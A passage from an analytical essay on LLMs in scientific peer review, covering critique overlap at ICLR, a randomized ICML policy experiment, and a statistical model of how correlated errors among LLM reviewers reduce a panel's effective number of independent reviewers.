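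The detector might also have picked out people who tend to raise common criticisms whether or not they use an LLM. But among reviews from 2020 to 2023, the ones the detector rated most LLM-like didn't overlap noticeably more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped less.

This is good evidence that flagged reviews of a paper repeat each other more, but it doesn't establish that LLMs caused the rise at ICLR. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by that amount for every pair of reviews, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Some reviewers whose reviews weren't flagged may have taken their criticisms from an LLM and written them up in their own words, which a detector can't pick up.

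The detectors give conflicting evidence on whether LLM use increased. MELD flagged 45% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 63% in 2027, while a second detector flagged about 17% in both years. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished. Reviewers who use LLMs may also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much time they spend on a review, and comparing reviews of the same paper can't control for these differences.

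ICLR also changed its review form in 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses. That could have led reviewers to focus on the same main problems, whether or not they used an LLM.

### A randomized experiment

A randomized experiment avoids many of these problems. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran one at ICML 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The conference had two policies for reviewers, one that banned LLMs and one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

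Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The organizers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average.

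The experiment tested the policies, not LLM use, and many reviewers ignored the ban. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using an LLM. Among the reviewers assigned at random, a detector classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. By that measure, the policy changed about 13% of reviews. If LLM involvement raised a review's score by half a point, the average score would have been only about 0.06 points higher under the permissive policy, which is within the margin of error.

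Average scores also can't show whether reviewers agree more. If two reviewers would have given a paper 3 and 5 on their own, but both give it 4 with an LLM's help, the average is the same. The spread of average scores across papers does give an indirect clue. When reviewers' scores are more strongly correlated, their individual errors cancel out less, so the papers' averages should vary more. Their standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, which gives no sign of greater agreement.

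A better test would measure critique overlap for the randomly assigned reviewers. Gusev couldn't do this because the public data don't show which policy each reviewer followed, but the organizers could.

### Correlated scores

In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the two LLMs' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers' scores for the same 60 papers correlated at 0.14 with each other. The LLMs therefore agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, and agreed much better with each other. With only 60 papers, the true correlation between the LLMs could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

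Agreement between reviewers is a problem if they make the same errors. Suppose *k* reviewers' errors all have variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has a variance of

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

With *n* independent reviewers, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

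| Error correlation | Two reviewers | Four reviewers | Ten reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Four reviewers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.2, but only 1.3 if their errors correlate at 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

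### Do the models share errors?

This formula uses the correlation between the LLMs' errors, but 0.49 is the correlation between their scores. The two LLMs might agree because they recognize good papers, because they make the same mistakes, or for both reasons. If all of their agreement came from recognizing good papers, their error correlation would be 0, and four such reviewers would be worth four independent ones. If none of it did, their error correlation would be 0.49, and the four would be worth 1.6.

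Baumann and colleagues argue that LLMs make correlated errors because they learn from similar data. This is plausible, but the study measured only scores. To measure errors, we would need to know what score each paper deserved.

We can roughly estimate how many independent reviewers a group of LLMs is equivalent to by treating the opinion that human reviewers share as correct. Human scores correlated at 0.18 across ICLR 2026, so that opinion accounts for about 18% of the variance in one reviewer's scores. The correlations observed for LLMs roughly fit a split in which 15% of the variance in a model's scores comes from the opinion humans share, 34% from something only the LLMs share, and 51% from the model's individual variation. Everything except the first 15% counts as error, so the LLMs' errors correlate at 0.34 / 0.85, or 0.4, and four LLMs are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

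With these numbers, the expected correlation between a panel's average score and the shared human opinion is:

| Panel | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One human | 0.42 |
| One LLM | 0.39 |
| Four humans | 0.68 |
| Three humans and one LLM | 0.67 |
| Four LLMs | 0.49 |

One LLM reviewer is almost as good as one human reviewer, and replacing one of four humans with an LLM does hardly any harm. But adding more LLMs helps much less than adding more humans. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the criticisms reviewers raised.

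The estimate depends on two models, one prompt and 60 papers. Some of the judgments the LLMs share might also reflect real merits that people overlook, rather than errors. Like the noise ceiling, the estimate can't detect mistakes that human reviewers share.

Evidence from real decisions is hard to interpret. On 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and LLM-generated reviews, average human ratings predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for ratings from the LLM-generated reviews. The researchers present this gap as a practical drawback of LLMs judging alike. But papers usually had more human reviews than LLM-generated ones, so the human average was less noisy. Among papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were 0.80 for human ratings and 0.75 for LLM ratings. Area chairs may also have given less weight to the LLM-generated reviews, since the organizers had warned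 them about some of those reviews.

### Training reviewers on LLM-written reviews

Developers often train automated reviewers on conference reviews, more and more of which are written with help from LLMs. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) tests the effect of training a model on machine-written reviews. The model's ratings became more concentrated, and its reviews became more alike, both for the same paper and across papers. Models already trained on machine-written reviews were also more susceptible to these effects when later trained on such reviews again.

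The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. They used embeddings to measure the variety of the text, which may reflect style more than opinions. According to the study, this collapse isn't inevitable, and more varied reviews aren't necessarily better. The study's own system was trained once on selected official reviews, and its judgments stayed relatively diverse.

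How much LLM reviews vary seems to depend heavily on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a review diversity score of 0.43 for human committees and 0.01–0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. Its own system, in which several LLM agents search the literature and question the paper, scored 0.31.

### How much of this concerns novelty?

None of these studies tested whether LLMs' novelty judgments are more alike than experts' are. Baumann and colleagues used overall ratings, and the overlap figures for the *Nature*-family papers combine every kind of criticism.

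The closest evidence is Gusev's data, which suggest that novelty did not drive the rise in overlap between reviewers' criticisms at ICLR. When Gusev removed all criticisms about clarity, novelty and reproducibility, overlap still rose from 11.9% to 21.9%. Among the problems that reviewers shared, the proportion involving any of these topics fell from 28% to 22%. These figures don't separate novelty from the other two topics, and complaints about clarity have become much less common. Reviewers may also be mentioning novelty less often, as other research on LLM-assisted ICLR reviews suggests.

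An earlier change to ICLR's form shows that overlap can increase without LLMs. In 2023, the form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Deleting that field from the reviews lowered overlap by 1.1 points, while deleting the questions field from the 2024 reviews lowered it by only 0.2. Asking every reviewer about the same topics seems to make them repeat each other, so prompting several LLMs to assess novelty might have the same effect.

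Critique overlap is also a crude measure of agreement about novelty. Gusev counts two criticisms as the same even if the reviewers support them with different evidence, and so do Kim, Yoon and colleagues. Two reviewers who call a method unoriginal could count as making the same criticism even if they cite different earlier papers. But the second citation could be very useful to an area chair, especially if the first turns out to be irrelevant.

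LLMs don't always agree closely when their novelty judgments are compared directly. The two LLMs in *rTaste* disagreed about nearly a quarter of the proposed experiments, mostly because one applied a stricter standard. Nobody compared them with a pair of experts on the same task, so we can't tell whether experts would have disagreed more.

The claim that LLMs share blind spots about novelty is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because models learn from much of the same literature and may fail to recall the same obscure papers. If each of four reviewers has a 70% chance of missing an earlier paper that already contains the idea, all four will miss it 24% of the time if their knowledge is independent, but 70% of the time if they know exactly the same papers. Their agreement will then make the mistake look like a reliable judgment.

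Researchers could test whether LLM reviewers tend to miss the same earlier work by using ideas whose closest predecessor is already known, such as those in the ICLR disputes that Liu and Zhai collected. Several LLMs and several experts would each look for the earlier paper. If the LLMs miss the same papers more often than expected from their individual success rates, and the experts don't, the LLMs share a weakness that adding more LLMs won't fix.
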